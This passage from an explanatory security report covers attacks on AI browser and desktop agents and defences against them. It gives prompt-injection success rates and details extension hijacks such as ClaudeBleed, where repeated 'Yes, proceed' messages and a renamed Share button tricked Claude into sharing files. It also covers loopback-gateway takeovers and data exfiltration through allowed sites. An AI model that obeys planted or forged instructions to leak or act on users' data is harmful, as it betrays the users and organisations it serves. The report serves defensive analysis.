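Chrome also has a model, which Parker calls the User Alignment Critic, that reviews each action before it takes effect. The main model reads the pages and plans the actions, while the critic receives only the user's goal and a description of the proposed action. If the action doesn't serve the goal, the critic rejects it and the main model has to plan again. After repeated failures, Chrome can return control to the user.

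The separation is useful because an attacker can influence the critic only through an action that the main model proposes. However, the critic also has less context. It should catch an agent that opens a bank's site during a search for T-shirts, but it would be less able to judge whether the agent should enter Maria's employee number in a supplier's form that asks for a reference number. Another program scans each page for injected instructions while the main model works, and can block actions that the page appears to have caused. Google acknowledges that this program will miss some attacks.

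Parker mentions automated attacks that Google runs against Chrome's agent but gives no success rate, so outsiders can't tell how much each layer contributes.

### What a low injection rate means

Companies also train their models to ignore injected instructions. Google, for example, adds known attacks to Gemini's training. OpenAI describes prompt injection as an open challenge for agents such as the one in Atlas. Published attack success rates have fallen a lot, but they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets, whether the attacker can adapt, and which safeguards are switched on.

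In November 2025, Anthropic tested Claude for Chrome against an attacker that adapted its approach and had 100 attempts in each environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0 percent of attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4 percent against the model with new safeguards. VentureBeat reported that 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded against the later Opus 4.8 without safeguards, in a test that also used an adaptive attacker and covered 129 browser environments. The attacker may well have improved between the two tests, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse.

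With Opus 5, the rate then fell to zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. Part of that drop may come from safeguards, which the 31.5 percent figure excludes. The result is very good, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent might meet, it would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3 percent per scenario. Attackers don't choose at random, so the rate they achieve could be higher.

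Anthropic has since released newer models, including Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test, but also reports that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.963 for robustness, where 1 is perfect, down from 0.998 for GPT-5.4. That test used known attacks on one kind of input, with no attacker adapting to the model's responses. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had low failure rates against attacks made directly through chat and higher rates against attacks through tools and outside content, which are the kind a browser agent mostly faces.

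Even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed, at least one success can become likely over many attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1 percent, that chance is about 10 percent over 10 attempts, 63 percent over 100 and 99 percent over 500.

A model that resists one wording in a given situation will often resist similar ones, so attempts aren't independent, and one failure makes another more likely. Two published curves show this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7 percent of the time in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports that a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time against Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

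| Model | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula therefore overstates the risk from a persistent attacker, increasingly so as the number of attempts grows. But the measured rates for repeated attempts are still many times higher than those for a single attempt. Safeguards lowered the Opus 4.6 rate after 200 attempts only to 57.1 percent.

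Opus 5 did far better on Gray Swan's test, where attacks had a 2.0 percent success rate after 15 attempts. If the attempts are independent, that is roughly 0.13 percent per attempt, or about 13 percent over 100 attempts. The outside tests by Wang and colleagues used earlier models, so their rates probably overstate how often an agent running Opus 5 would leak data.

An attacker who plants text on a popular page can target many people at once instead of repeatedly trying one person. If 10,000 people's agents read the page and each has a 0.1 percent chance of obeying the text, the attacker can expect about ten victims. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, although agents running the same model may mostly resist or mostly fail together.

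## Can a browser extension take control of an AI agent?

A browser extension can sometimes give an attacker more control over an AI agent than text planted on a web page, which the agent may ignore. If the extension can write into the page through which the agent receives its instructions, the agent receives the attacker's text as a request from its user.

### What an extension may touch

Chrome and related browsers rank software in levels, with web pages at the bottom, extensions above them, and the browser's own components at the top. According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, an extension may read and change web pages if it has permission, but it may not command the browser's core components. It also may not interfere with another extension, because the browser runs each one in its own environment.

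One common permission lets an extension run a script in the pages of particular sites, as a translation tool does when it replaces the text on a page. The script can also run as part of the page itself, where other software can't easily tell it from the site's own code. Another common permission, declarativeNetRequest, lets an extension set rules that block or alter network traffic, which ad blockers use to stop requests to advertisers.

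Neither permission lets an extension command another extension or the browser. But companies that build browser agents have often let a web page command a much more powerful program in the browser. *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports a description of this design by the security company Forever Security. One part of the agent runs on the developer's servers and decides what to do, while another runs in the browser, where it can see the screen and take actions. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted web page, such as perplexity.ai. Extensions may alter web pages, so an extension that alters the trusted page can send commands to the browser part.

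Adding an agent can expand the access that an old extension permission gives. Suppose Maria installed a grammar checker two years ago and let it change text on claude.ai, the website of Anthropic's chatbot. At the time, it could read and alter her chats. If she has since added an agent that accepts commands from claude.ai, the same permission may also give the extension access to her email, without any new prompt from her browser.

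### The Gemini panel in Chrome

Google's Gemini Live in Chrome is an assistant in a side panel. The panel loads the Gemini web app from the same address that anyone can open in an ordinary tab, but Chrome gives the panel extra powers, including access to local files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone.

An extension with the right permissions can alter the Gemini app in an ordinary tab. Extensions are supposed to work this way, and the change gives them no special powers. Unit 42 found that an extension's network rules also applied to the copy of the app in the panel, so an extension could insert its own code there and run it with the panel's powers.

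In the researchers' demonstration to Google, an ordinary extension switched on the camera and microphone without the user's consent. It also reached local files and folders, took screenshots of other tabs, and displayed a phishing page inside the Gemini panel, where a user would have little reason to distrust it. The user only had to open Gemini. Unit 42 reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and Google reproduced it and released a fix in early January 2026. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-0628 in the public catalogue of software flaws, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA rated its severity 8.8 out of 10.

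The inserted code used the panel's powers directly, without going through the language model, so the attack would have worked even if the model had ignored every injected instruction. Strictly speaking, the extension took control of the agent's tools rather than the agent itself.

### ClaudeBleed

Claude in Chrome (formerly Claude for Chrome) is an extension, so an attack on it by another extension crosses a boundary between extensions that the browser is supposed to enforce. LayerX reported such an attack, which became known as ClaudeBleed, to Anthropic on 27 April 2026.

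An extension can list websites whose pages may send it messages. Anthropic's extension listed claude.ai so that the company's own site could start tasks. The extension checked that each message came from claude.ai, but it could not identify which script on the page had sent it. LayerX wrote a small extension that ran a script as part of the claude.ai page. The script's messages looked just like Anthropic's own, and one type of message could carry any text as a task for Claude.

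LayerX used this to make Claude share a file from Google Drive with an outsider, send an email, and copy source code from a private GitHub repository. In another demonstration, Claude summarised the user's last five emails, sent the summary to an outside address, and deleted the sent message.

Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but LayerX found that repeatedly sending "Yes, proceed" eventually satisfied it, even when Claude had asked for a more specific answer. The rogue extension couldn't see into Claude's side panel, so it kept sending the message and watched for results, such as a file becoming shared. The approvals arrived by the same route as the forged request, so they were no evidence that the user had agreed.

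Some actions stayed blocked, such as sharing a company's Drive files with outsiders. To get past these restrictions, the researchers changed what Claude saw on the page. They removed words such as "private" and "password", renamed the Share button "Request feedback", and told Claude to click "Request feedback". Claude clicked the button, which shared the file.

The trick resembles ScreenSwap, the demonstration in which altered screenshots disguised one button as another, but LayerX deceived a working agent and changed the page itself instead of the screenshot. This is harder to catch because a guard program that takes its own screenshot would capture the false label too.

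LayerX says its extension had no permissions. Its permissions list was empty, but the extension still had to name claude.ai as a site where its script would run, and Chrome treats that as access to read and change data on the site. An extension would presumably need the same access to Google Drive to rename a button there, and with that access it could probably have clicked Share itself. The renamed button is therefore better evidence about Claude's judgement than about whether the attacker gained new powers.

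### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic told LayerX on 28 April that the report duplicated an earlier one, and that an upcoming release would remove the code that accepted these messages. Version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that code but added an approval step in Claude's side panel for actions such as opening or operating a page.

The new step was an improvement, because the browser isolates the side panel and another extension can't press the buttons in it. But Claude for Chrome also has an "Act without asking" mode that skips approvals. LayerX could detect when a user had switched it on, and the attack then worked as before. LayerX also found a way to open a second side panel that behaved as if the mode were on, even for users who had left it off. CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reports that Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment.

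Anthropic made a further change in May so that scripts on claude.ai could no longer send Claude arbitrary text and could only trigger nine fixed tasks (The Hacker News, 2026). Three were practice tasks for new users, three operated DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc and calendar.

Manifold Security, another security company, found that other extensions could still start these tasks. According to Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail*, the earlier patch had changed which requests were possible without changing who could make them. Anthropic's extension opened a task when it detected a click on the matching button on claude.ai. Browsers mark whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension didn't check the mark, so a rogue extension could create the button and click it with a script.

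In the default mode, the forged click started a task, but the user still had to approve it by pressing a button in the side panel before Claude read anything. Manifold rated the flaw's severity at 7.7 out of 10 in that mode and 9.6 in "Act without asking" mode, where the task ran without the user's approval.

The second score looks high for the tasks that only read. An attacker could make Claude open the inbox but couldn't change the fixed wording to say where the contents should go, and another extension can't read the side panel. Other tasks could do lasting damage. For example, TechRadar reports that the Salesforce task could change records of sales leads without asking.

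Manifold also found that the side panel took its permission mode from its own web address, so a certain setting in the address opened the panel with approvals already off. Only Anthropic's extension could build such an address, so outsiders couldn't use this flaw on its own. But if a later bug let them set the address, they could turn off approvals, the only step that protected users in the default mode.

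Manifold reported both problems on 21 May. Anthropic acknowledged them the next day and then closed both reports. It said the ClaudeBleed report, which "remains open pending a complete fix", already covered the forged click. It considered the other problem harmless because the extension used that setting only for tasks the user had agreed to run unattended. On 7 July Manifold found the same code in version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had first examined. The Hacker News unpacked that version and confirmed both problems in the code, which makes the forged click one of the better-supported findings about Claude for Chrome. It knew of no patch as of 14 July.

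Anthropic took the extension out of beta in late August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026). The new version can approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* explains that a separate program called a classifier first checks each action against the user's request, much like the critic in Chrome.

The announcement includes good results on a new set of attacks from professional testers. Without extra safeguards, 3.8 percent of the attacks that reached Claude Opus 5 succeeded. None succeeded once Anthropic added the classifier and a scanner for suspicious content. With both in place, the attack success rate against Claude Fable 5 was 0.3 percent.

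These tests covered ordinary prompt injection, and the announcement doesn't mention rogue extensions. The classifier may do little to stop them, because it compares Claude's actions with the request it was given. If an extension forged that request, the actions may well match it.

The design has also changed since July. On some plans, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, according to the company's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. The flaws in version 1.0.80 may therefore no longer exist in the same form.

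### One extension, five products

In September 2026, Gal Weizman of Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks that use the same basic method against five products. One of the five flaws is the Chrome flaw, and The Hacker News credits him with the first detailed public account of it, in March. The extension needed the two permissions described earlier, to change web pages and to alter network traffic. Together they let it insert its code into the page that controls each agent's body.

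A browser extension can give an AI agent instructions that appear to come from the user, a technique Weizman calls prompt forcing. Trent (2026), in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*, distinguishes it from ordinary prompt injection because the extension supplies its own complete set of instructions. In one demonstration, the agent summarised the user's emails and sent the summary to the attacker. Training against prompt injection does little to prevent this, because an agent has to follow its user's instructions to be useful.

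| Product | What the extension gained | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome with Gemini | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fixed in January 2026; paid $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | Paid $7,000 |
| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; paid $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | Paid $900 |
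| Claude for Chrome | Control of the agent | Paid $600 |

Comet fared worst. Perplexity built the browser around its agent and gave the agent broad powers, so the extension could read any file on the computer. In Edge, the extension could direct the agent but couldn't read local files or use the camera. The Edge flaw has a severity rating of 4.2, less than half that of Chrome's.

The Chrome and Edge flaws have entries in the public catalogue and fixed version numbers. The other three results rely on Forever Security's own account. On 20 September, Trent listed patches from Google and Microsoft but mentioned only payments from the other vendors. A payment suggests that a company took the report seriously, but it doesn't show that the company fixed the flaw.

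### From the browser to the operating system

Weizman's next attack reached outside the browser. Claude Dispatch let people send work from a phone or another device to Claude Desktop, an agent that can open local files and run commands. Weizman reports in *ThisBash Escape* (November 2026) that an ordinary logged-in session on claude.ai could also send work to Claude Desktop. An extension that controlled the claude.ai page could therefore instruct the desktop agent.

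In his demonstration, the extension used four prepared prompts to ask Claude to install an unfamiliar software package, and it clicked the "Allow" buttons automatically. An extension's script could press these buttons because they were on a web page, unlike the approvals in Claude for Chrome's side panel. When Claude hesitated, the extension posed as the user and sent a reassuring reply, and Claude went ahead. The package opened the computer's calculator, a traditional harmless way to prove that an attacker can run code.

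The extension never broke out of the browser's sandbox. It stayed within its permissions throughout, and the desktop agent did the rest.

Dispatch also let a browser on one computer reach the desktop agent on another. Suppose Claude Desktop is running on Maria's work laptop, signed in to her personal Claude account, and she also uses that account in her browser at home. A malicious extension on the home computer could have run commands on the work laptop, even if the laptop had no extensions.

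Weizman reported the flaw on 14 May, and Anthropic accepted it as valid. The company said it would retire Dispatch and aimed to do so by the end of October. Weizman says extensions can carry out the same attack through Claude Code Remote Control and Claude Cowork, because both also let a web session direct an agent on the user's machine. His demonstration covers only Dispatch, so the only support for this claim so far is his statement and the similarity of the designs.

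### Is a malicious extension already a lost battle?

All these attacks start with a malicious extension in the victim's browser. Unit 42 acknowledges that many people in security find them uninteresting for that reason. A malicious extension with access to every site can read Maria's email and act in her name without using an agent.

In *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords*, Cubbins (2026) reports real attacks in which a group of Chrome and Edge extensions disabled security controls, injected malicious code and stole saved logins. By contrast, The Hacker News describes the BragJack findings as demonstrations, not attacks seen in use.

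The first step isn't rare, though. Weizman says that nearly every company browser has extensions. According to Unit 42, attackers have put a growing number of malicious extensions into the official stores in recent years, and many people may install one before the store removes it. It has also seen criminals hijack or buy legitimate extensions and send a malicious version to everyone who already had them. Chrome installs updates automatically and normally asks users again only if the new version needs wider permissions, so a buyer can use whatever access people granted to the previous owner.

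Unit 42 gives no figures for any of this, and both companies sell protection against such attacks. There is no reliable figure for how often harmless extensions turn malicious, so nobody can say how many people these attacks might reach.

How much an attacker gains by controlling the agent depends on what the extension could already do by itself. If it can run scripts on every site, control of the agent in Edge or Opera Neon adds fairly little, because the extension could already reach the same accounts. The agent may still save the attacker some work, since a one-sentence instruction can replace a program written for each website, and its actions may look more ordinary to a monitoring system.

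By contrast, an extension that can alter only claude.ai can read Maria's chats without the agent, but through the original ClaudeBleed flaw it could also reach her email, her Drive files and her private code. A user who reads the permission list carefully would see only the name of a chatbot's website, and an extension store's reviewer might not see anything alarming either.

Even an extension that can alter every site gains something from access to the operating system. Browsers are supposed to stop extensions from running arbitrary commands on the computer and from accessing local files without the user's permission. The Chrome flaw, the Comet attack and the Dispatch attack all got past those limits. Google rewarded the report of the Chrome flaw and fixed it in the browser, which suggests it thought a user with a bad extension could still be protected.

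So the objection is reasonable for extensions that already have very broad access, as long as the agent stays inside the browser. It is much weaker for extensions with narrow access, and it fails for agents that can open files or run commands.

### Checking who sent the command

Each flaw arose because the agent accepted a command based on where it came from, without verifying who had sent it. LayerX recommends that Anthropic's extension accept messages only from extensions it knows, or require the page to sign its requests.

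The first option is fairly strong, because the browser identifies which extension sent a message and the sender can't fake that. But claude.ai is a website, not an extension, so Anthropic would have to give up starting tasks from the site or send them by another route. Signatures would still let the site start tasks, but they are weaker because a rogue script running in the page may be able to use the page's signing key or get the page to sign a forged request.

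Manifold suggests fixing the forged click with one line of code that rejects clicks made by scripts. This would stop the attack Manifold demonstrated, but an extension that can alter the page might still place the button invisibly under something the user wants to click, and the browser would mark that click as genuine.

An agent would be safer if it took commands only from a place that other extensions can't alter, such as its own side panel or a desktop window. Browser makers could also stop extensions from altering any page that commands an agent, as Chrome already does for its own settings pages. Anthropic can't protect claude.ai this way on its own, because Chrome decides which extensions may run there.

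### Tying an approval to one action

LayerX also recommends that each approval cover one specific action and work only once. A stream of "Yes, proceed" messages would then fail because none of them would match the pending action. The approval also has to come from somewhere the extension can't reach. The approval step in version 1.0.70 met that condition until somebody switched it off, but the buttons in the Dispatch attack did not.

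The wording of the approval request also matters. If the agent takes it from the page, a user could see a harmless-looking question about clicking "Request feedback". A useful request would name the file and the person about to receive it. The agent may not know either for certain, since it sees only a button on somebody else's website, so the website might have to supply the details. People also stop reading requests that come too often.

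The Hacker News advises users of Claude for Chrome to turn off "Act without asking" and to check which of their extensions can read or change data on claude.ai. Turning off the setting restores the approval step but doesn't stop the forged click that comes before it.

### Fewer extensions near the agent

A company can reduce the risk without waiting for software fixes. Chrome lets administrators block all extensions except those on an allowlist of approved extensions. Administrators can also block extensions from running scripts on specific sites, such as claude.ai or gemini.google.com. This second restriction would inconvenience few people, since few need an extension to alter a chatbot's page, and it works even if an approved extension later becomes malicious.

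An allowlist alone is weaker against that danger, because the company approves an extension as it is on one day and a new owner can change it later. Administrators would need to check an extension again when it gets a new owner or asks for more access, but a malicious update may not need new permissions.

Anthropic also lets administrators on its Enterprise plan limit Claude in Chrome to approved sites. This doesn't prevent a forged request, but it limits the sites the request can reach. *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (Borah, 2026) argues that companies should consider the agent's authority separately from bugs. Patching a bug doesn't reduce the authority the agent has while it works.

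For an individual, the simplest measure is probably a separate browser profile for the agent. Each Chrome profile has its own extensions, cookies and saved passwords. If Maria installs only the agent in a new profile, her grammar checker can't alter the page that sends the agent commands. She can also log in to only the sites the agent needs, which limits the damage if something else goes wrong. However, she would have to switch profiles to use the agent, and it couldn't help with a page already open in her usual profile.

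A separate browser profile doesn't help when the agent receives commands through an online account. If Maria stays signed in to the same Claude account in her everyday profile, an extension there might still reach a desktop agent through a feature that works like Dispatch. She would need a second account for the agent that runs commands, and to avoid signing in to it in any browser with extensions she doesn't trust, including the one at home.

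## Does network segmentation still hold when an agent runs inside the network?

Segmentation still limits which machines an agent can connect to. If the firewall gives Maria's laptop no route to the payroll database, an agent on the laptop has no route to it either, even if it reads a web page with instructions to connect. But segmentation only restricts connections between machines. If the agent follows instructions in text a stranger wrote, the stranger can use it to get to anything the laptop can reach.

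### The path through the laptop

Maria's company keeps plans for an unreleased product on an internal wiki. Nobody outside can connect to the wiki, but her laptop can, and it can also reach the public web. She asks a desktop agent to compare the plans with what the trade press has written about a competitor. The situation has four points, with an arrow wherever information can flow:

- Public page → agent: the agent reads a news article, including any instruction that a stranger left in the comments.
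- Internal wiki → agent: the agent reads the plans.
- Agent → external site: the agent sends a request to a site on the internet.

The company wanted to block every path from the wiki to the external site, but the firewall blocks only a direct connection. It checks each connection separately and permits the laptop to contact the news site, the wiki and the external site, so the plans can go from the wiki to the agent and then to the external site.

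The laptop connected both sides before the agent arrived, but only Maria or malware could carry anything across. Now that the agent runs on it, instructions planted in a comment under a news article may be enough. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta* cites a Google study of public web pages that found planted instructions ranging from pranks to attempts at stealing data. Malicious attempts rose 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though he says the best-known attacks are still researchers' demonstrations.

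The "lethal trifecta" is Simon Willison's name for an agent that can read private data, read untrusted content and communicate externally. Removing any one of these abilities blocks this route for stealing data. To keep the private data secret, the natural one to remove is external communication.

That cut is harder to make than it looks, because an agent allowed to open any web page can also send data to any site by putting the data in the URL it requests.

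It may be easier to split the job between two agents. One could read the trade press with no route to the wiki, and the other could read the wiki with no route to the internet. Maria would pass the first agent's notes to the second. The notes might still contain a planted instruction, but the second agent couldn't send the plans outside the network. The instruction could still lead it to delete or alter wiki pages, so it should have read-only access.

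### Services that accept only local connections

A firewall between zones does not affect connections that stay inside one computer. Many agent tools use a loopback service, a program that accepts network connections only from the computer it runs on. OpenClaw, an always-on personal agent, has one called the gateway, which handles logins, stores settings and passes commands to the agent and to the owner's other connected devices.

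A loopback service accepts connections only from its own computer, but a web browser on that computer runs scripts from every site its user visits. If one of those scripts connects to the service, the connection meets the restriction because it comes from the same computer.

The same-origin policy gives limited help because it doesn't cover WebSockets, which are connections that stay open and carry messages both ways. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's site in a field called the Origin header, and the service has to check that header.

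Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (February 2026) describes how a script on any website could open a WebSocket to the gateway and guess its password. The gateway limited repeated guesses but exempted local connections, so the researchers made hundreds of guesses per second from an ordinary browser, enough to try a list of common passwords in less than a second. The gateway didn't log the failures. Once the script had the password, the gateway registered the script as a trusted device without asking the owner, again because the connection was local.

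The attacker could then instruct the agent and run commands on connected devices. The attacker had the owner's controls, so they didn't need to plant text to fool the model. OpenClaw's volunteers released a fix, version 2026.2.25, within 24 hours. Guessing would not have worked against gateways that used a long random token instead of a password.

Another flaw exposed the token itself. The gateway's control page accepted a gateway address from a link and sent the stored token to that address as soon as the page loaded. A crafted link could send the token to an attacker, who could use it to change the agent's restrictions and run commands. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* describes how a scan found the flaw, which combined steps that were each safe in isolation. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026), the attack worked even if the gateway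 listened only on loopback, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw.

These were two of many reports. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026, though the number partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws. The paper also explains that flaws in the gateway matter so much because the gateway connects all the other components, so an attacker who controls it can reach them all.

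### AutoJack

The owner doesn't have to visit a hostile page if the agent has its own browser. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) described an attack called AutoJack on AutoGen Studio, its open-source tool for prototyping agent systems. The attack combined three weaknesses in a loopback service that AutoGen Studio ran to start helper programs for agents.

The service accepted WebSocket connections only if the Origin header named the local computer. It didn't require a login, even when the developer had turned on logins for the rest of the program. AutoGen Studio's general login check skipped these connections because the service was supposed to check logins itself, but nobody had written that check. The service then started whatever program the request specified.

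For the demonstration, the researchers built an agent that summarised web pages, ran it on the same machine as AutoGen Studio, and gave it the address of a hostile page. When the agent's browser opened the page, a script on it connected to AutoGen Studio, which started the calculator under the developer's account. The model didn't have to obey anything on the page, so training it to ignore planted instructions would not have helped once the page was open.

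Microsoft says that the origin check passed because whatever the agent's browser loads "inherits the localhost identity". This explanation is doubtful because a browser normally reports the site that a page came from, whoever is using the browser, and Microsoft agrees that the check would have stopped the same page in a person's own tab. The demonstration worked, so the connection did get past the check somehow. A simpler reason not to rely on the check is that a program that connects without a browser can put any origin in the header, and many agents can run such programs.

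Few people were at risk because the vulnerable service was only in development code on GitHub, and Microsoft fixed it before any packaged release included it. The service now requires the normal login check and no longer takes the program's name from the WebSocket request.

### Browser debugging ports

Programmers' tools and many browser agents control Chrome through the Chrome DevTools Protocol. *When your user is an AI agent*, a personal post by a member of the Chrome team, explains that this protocol has no authentication. If someone starts Chrome with a debugging port open, any program on the computer can connect to it, read every cookie, attach to every tab and run scripts in any page.

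The risk resembles AutoJack's, because a powerful service again trusts any connection from the same computer. A company might deny a coding agent browser tools but let it run commands. If another tool had left a debugging port open on Maria's everyday browser, the agent could still use her logged-in sessions.

Google has made that less likely. Since version 136, Chrome no longer opens the port for the user's default profile, so a tool has to use a separate one with its own cookies and encryption key. Version 144 added a way to connect to the everyday profile, but the user has to switch it on and approve each connection. The approval ends when the tool disconnects or the browser restarts. An approved tool still gets access to everything in the profile, though, and a separate profile doesn't protect accounts that someone has logged in to there.

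### How many gateways are on the internet

OpenClaw's gateway listens only on loopback by default, and the project recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote access. Many owners have instead exposed it directly to the internet. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, attributes this to misconfigured containers, cloud installations and deliberate choice.

Nobody knows exactly how many OpenClaw instances have been exposed to the internet. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* found 21,639 on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Less than two weeks later, Constantinescu (2026) reported in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* that the security company SecurityScorecard had counted more than 135,000. But according to Penligent, the firm Bitsight observed only about 30,000 between 27 January and 8 February. Longform.social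 reports that Censys counted 63,070 at the end of March, while *ASTELD* repeats a figure of more than 500,000 from about the same time.

The estimates differ by a factor of eight, which is too much for an average to be useful. Part of the difference comes from how scanners identify the software. According to longform.social, some count only machines whose replies name it, which misses many, while others recognise it by its behaviour. A count in the tens of thousands seems safe, but the half-million figure needs better support.

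Most of the exposed gateways that Censys found still required a token, and *ASTELD* reports that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000, or about 3 percent of its total. At least 30 percent of the gateways Censys found ran on Alibaba's cloud, so the counts provide little information about laptops behind a company firewall.

People were looking for these machines. Between 10 March and 13 April, a decoy server run for the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI tools and companies.

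### Authentication on local services

The most direct fix is to treat a local connection like any other connection. Microsoft advises developers never to run a sensitive control service on loopback without authentication. The OpenClaw flaws show that a password alone isn't enough. The service also needs to limit password guesses from every address, get the owner's approval before trusting a new device, and never send its token to an address that came from a link.

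With those measures, authentication should protect well against web pages, because a page's script can't normally read a token stored on the computer. It protects much less against other programs in the same account. If the token is in a settings file that Maria can read, an agent running as Maria can read it too. Microsoft therefore also recommends running the agent's browser under a different operating-system account, or in a container or virtual machine.

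### The browser's permission prompt

Browsers can also stop the page before it reaches the service. According to Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026), Chrome has asked the user since version 142 before letting a public website connect to the computer itself or to devices on the local network, such as a router. Version 145 split this into two permissions, one for the computer and one for the network.

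Chrome's local network access prompt didn't cover WebSockets at first, so it would not have stopped the attack on OpenClaw's gateway in February. Chrome 147 closed that gap in April 2026, according to Localtonet's *Chrome Local Network Access for APIs and WebSockets* (2026). Google gave companies a temporary way to opt out, which it planned to remove in version 152. CyberInsider reported that Firefox 153 turned on a similar protection by default on desktop. Linuxiac's *Firefox 154 Adds WebSocket Local Network Protection and New AI Controls* reports that Firefox 154 extended it to WebSockets. As of February, the Chrome team had heard nothing definite from the developers of Safari's engine.

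*Intent to Ship* (Chromestatus, 2026) announced a related change that month, but some gaps remained. Chrome didn't restrict a page that sent the whole tab to a local address, and it didn't yet ask the user before a site on the local network connected to the user's own computer. A compromised printer's web page might therefore still reach an agent's gateway. Extensions with permission for an address are also exempt, according to a reply to *Local network access restrictions* (Aronovich, 2025).

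The prompt's protection also depends on the user's answer. The prompt should be rare, since local WebSocket connections appear at roughly 0.1 percent in Chrome's usage statistics, according to another Chromestatus notice. But some legitimate sites make such connections to detect fraud, so people may learn to click Allow. Localtonet warns that clicking Allow only lets the browser attempt the connection. The service still has to check who is calling and what they are allowed to do.

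For agents, the larger problem is that the permission only governs web pages. If an agent runs a command that connects to a loopback service, no prompt appears because no browser is involved. An agent that controls the whole desktop could also click Allow itself. So although the permission is a good defence against a hostile page in Maria's browser, it does little to stop an agent that has already accepted a hostile instruction.

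### What an outbound allowlist misses

An outbound allowlist lets an agent contact only the sites on the list. A firewall or proxy can enforce it from outside the agent, so it still applies even when the model obeys a planted instruction. Researchers have tested this kind of filtering, along with other operating-system limits, on agents like OpenClaw.

McKerchar thinks comprehensive outbound controls can remove the trifecta entirely, "but at a cost". An agent that does research can't work from a short list of allowed sites, and somebody has to update the list whenever the agent needs a new service. Each agent should therefore have its own list. An agent that only answers questions about the wiki could work with access to just the wiki and the servers that run its model, while Maria's browser keeps its normal access.

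Even a short list of approved sites can let data out, because an attacker may have an account on one of them. If the agent may use GitHub, a planted instruction can tell it to post the plans in the attacker's repository. The firewall detects only an encrypted connection to GitHub, which the list permits. Webmail, shared documents and online forms have the same weakness. The model provider's service may have it too, since an attacker can also open an account there.

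An agent inside the network could probably still leak data through sites the company allows. In earlier tests, browser agents leaked data through Google searches, Google Forms and Reddit, which many companies permit. *DelegateGuard*'s proof also applies, because an allowlist doesn't check what the agent sends.

A company can also inspect the content of outgoing requests. McKerchar suggests keeping scrambled copies of the company's passwords and access keys, tying each to the service it belongs to, and blocking any request that sends one elsewhere. The company could save a lot of manual work by treating the first place a key is sent as its proper destination, but this would approve the wrong destination if an attacker used the key first. The method suits keys because they are exact strings, but it would not recognise the product plans after an agent had paraphrased them. The proxy also has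 to decrypt traffic to inspect it, which is expensive and sometimes breaks things.

McKerchar also proposes replacing general web access with fixed operations. The agent could ask for a list of firewall rules, for example, and a separate program would hold the password, make the request and return the answer. The agent could supply only the permitted values and couldn't choose the address. This is much more restrictive than approving a whole site, because an operation that creates a ticket in the company's own project can't post to somebody else's. But developers have to write every operation in advance, and McKerchar found no single project that provides the complete design. An operation such as "send an email" would still need a check on the recipient and the contents.

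### A separate network identity

A firewall can apply different rules to a user and her agent only if it can tell their connections apart. On most laptops it can't, because both sets of connections come from the same address and often from the same browser.

The agent needs its own identifier that the network can recognise. It could run in a virtual machine with its own address, or send everything through a proxy that requires the agent's own credentials. A firewall on the laptop can also apply different rules to different operating-system accounts. The company could then let Maria reach both the wiki and the web while blocking web access for the agent that reads the wiki. This makes the cut in the graph a rule that the firewall can enforce, and leaves a record of which connections the agent made.

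The separation fails if the agent can operate Maria's browser, because its requests then leave under her identity. It also fails if the wiki agent saves its notes in a shared folder that the web agent can read, which reopens a path from the wiki to the outside that the firewall doesn't block. Running the agent on a cloud computer would take it off the laptop, but if the company connects it to both the wiki and the web, all three arrows are present again.

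## What does a trusted device tell a company about the agents running on it?

Device trust gives a company very little information about the agents running on a device. The company can confirm that it recognizes the machine, that the machine meets certain security conditions, and that somebody logged in properly. In November 2026 Microsoft described a preview feature that adds installed AI apps to those conditions, but the feature misses many agents and can't detect what an agent is doing.

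### From enrolment to access

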